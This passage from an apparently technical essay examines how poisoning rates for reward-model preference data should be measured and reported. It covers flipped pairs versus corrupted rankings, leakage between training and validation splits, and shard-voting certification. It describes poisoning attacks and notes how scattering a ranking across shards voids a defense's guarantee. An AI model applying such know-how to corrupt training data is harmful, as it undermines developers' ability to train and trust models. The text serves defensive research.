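The main experiment in that paper flips 48,000 of 160,000 SHP pairs (30%), which the paper calls a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest possible effect, removing those pairs cut the distance between the poisoned and clean language models from 0.155 to 0.018. This case favored the defense, because K was exactly right and the defense removed the same pairs the attacker had flipped.

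SHP also shows why it can be wrong to assume that pairs are flipped independently. It has about nine pairs per prompt, which come from the vote totals of the replies in one discussion. Someone who manipulated the votes on a single reply could change every pair that includes it, but could not freely choose which of those pairs to flip.

### Which rates can we compare?

The poison rate is the same whether we count rankings or pairs if all rankings have the same length and the attacker reverses each one they corrupt. Otherwise, we can convert one rate to the other if we know the lengths of the corrupted rankings and how many pairs the attacker flipped in them.

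Converting poison rates to a common unit makes the arithmetic consistent, but two studies with the same rate of flipped pairs may still differ in how the attacker chose the pairs, whether the attacker could add text, and what counted as success. I would trust a comparison within one study, such as RankPoison against random flips, much more than one between a trigger attack and a reordering attack from different studies.

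Converting a poison rate by pairs into a rate by annotators requires a record of who labeled what. Public datasets often lack that record, and without it the rate by annotators can only be given as a range.

### Keeping each ranking whole

Developers usually set aside part of their data for validation, which means testing the model on examples it hasn't trained on. If they split the rankings into pairs and then put a random 10% of those pairs in the validation set, a reversed nine-way ranking has a 97.7% chance of having at least one pair there, and will have 3.6 there on average.

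Validation pairs can't reveal the corruption if they come from the same ranking as the training pairs. Suppose the reversed order is D, C, B, A, and the training set contains D over C, C over B and B over A, while D over A lands in the validation set. A reward model that has memorized the three false training pairs will also rank D over A, which validation will count as correct. Honest rankings leak in the same way, so validation accuracy is inflated with or without an attack.

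Developers can fix this by splitting the data before breaking the rankings into pairs, so that all the pairs from one prompt go into the same set. InstructGPT's developers also split customers' prompts by organization, which keeps similar requests from one customer together. Neither split removes corruption from the validation set. If an attacker corrupts a random 1% of all rankings, about 1% of the validation rankings will be corrupt too, and a dishonest labeler may have worked on both sets. To detect such corruption, a developer needs rankings from people who contributed nothing to the training set, or a small set that a trusted person has checked.

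The choice of unit matters even more for defenses that offer a mathematical guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, train one language model on each, and let the models vote on every token, or piece of text, in the response. They assume the worst, namely that an attacker who changes one data point controls the vote of the whole shard. Each captured shard can take one vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. The answer is therefore safe from k changed data points if

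votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1.

With 20 shards, as in their tests on HH-RLHF, even a unanimous vote is safe only up to k = 9.

HH-RLHF consists of single pairs, so a data point there is one labeling decision. Suppose a developer used the same scheme for nine-way rankings and scattered the 36 pairs from each ranking at random. Each ranking would have pairs in about 17 of the 20 shards, and corrupting ten shards is enough to overturn a unanimous vote. The guarantee against nine changed pairs would still hold, but it would not cover a single corrupted ranking. If each ranking stayed in one shard, the same unanimous vote would be safe from nine corrupted rankings, which could contain up to 324 false pairs.

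The guarantee has little margin. At k = 9, the basic voting method could certify the first token of the response for only 10% to 46% of test prompts, depending on the language model. The worst-case assumption is very cautious, though, because one false pair will seldom decide a shard's vote. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, which almost certainly reached every shard, voting still cut the attack's success rate from as much as 48.9% to below 6%. Scattering a ranking across shards therefore removes the guarantee, but perhaps not all of the practical protection.

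*COPA* (2022), a similar defense for systems that learn from recorded behavior, assigns each trajectory (the full record of one run) to a single shard, based only on that trajectory. For rankings, the developer should compute the shard from the prompt alone. If the calculation also used the order of the responses, an attacker could move a ranking to another shard by reordering it, and so affect two shards with one change.

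A data point may safely reach several models if the proof accounts for this. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training sample in more than one model and obtains stronger guarantees that way. Scattered pairs are a problem because the proof treats them as unrelated, even though one person's decision produced them all.

### A parallel from privacy

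Researchers who protect the privacy of labelers have faced the same choice of unit. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one item in a dataset barely changes the result of training, and a smaller value of its parameter ε means stronger protection. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier work on preference data protects one label at a time, while a user contributes many. Under that approach, a user's protection weakens as they contribute more labels.

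A simple way to protect labels is to flip some at random before training. With ε = 1 and one label per user, each label stays correct 73% of the time. To give the same protection to a user with m labels, the developer has to use ε/m for each label. With 36 labels, each stays correct only 50.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues instead divide the data by user and average the gradient over each user's labels, which limits what any one person can contribute. They then add noise. Per-ranking averaging similarly limits the contribution of each ranking. A developer worried about dishonest contractors could average over everything each contractor submitted, so that with 40 contractors, none would have more than 2.5% of the weight. But a careful contractor who ranked 3,000 prompts would then count for no more than one who ranked 100.

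*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025), which studies systems that learn from users' clicks which items to recommend, defines the attacker's budget in a way that fits a ranking attacker well. For each list shown, only the largest change to any item counts against the budget, so changing every item by that amount uses no more of it than changing one.

The right unit for a poison rate is whatever the attacker can corrupt in one act. If an intruder edits a file of pairs already split from rankings, the unit is a pair. If someone intercepts rankings one at a time, the unit is a ranking. If a company hires strangers to label its data, the unit is a labeler.

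### What a study should report

A reader can convert between all five rates if a study of corrupted rankings gives these figures:

- the number of rankings of each length, and how many of each length the attacker corrupted
- the number of pairs after rank-breaking, and how many the attacker flipped, added or deleted
- how the loss weights rankings of different lengths
- the number of annotators, how many rankings each supplied, and how many annotators were dishonest
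- how the attacker chose the rankings, and what else the attacker could change
- the rate within the targeted subject, if there is one
- whether the split into training and validation data kept rankings and annotators together

Measuring an attack's effect takes the same care, because an attack can succeed without lowering the reward model's overall accuracy. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 71.8% both before and after poisoning, but the share of cases in which it scored the attacker's kind of response above the one labelers preferred rose from 22% to 88%.

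For the mixed dataset described earlier, a full statement of the rate could read: "The attacker reversed 100 of the 1,000 nine-way rankings, chosen at random, and none of the 99,000 single pairs. This corrupted 0.1% of labeling tasks and flipped 3,600 of 135,000 pairs (2.67%). The loss averaged over each ranking's pairs, so the corrupted rankings had 0.1% of the weight. All 100 came from two of the 40 annotators."
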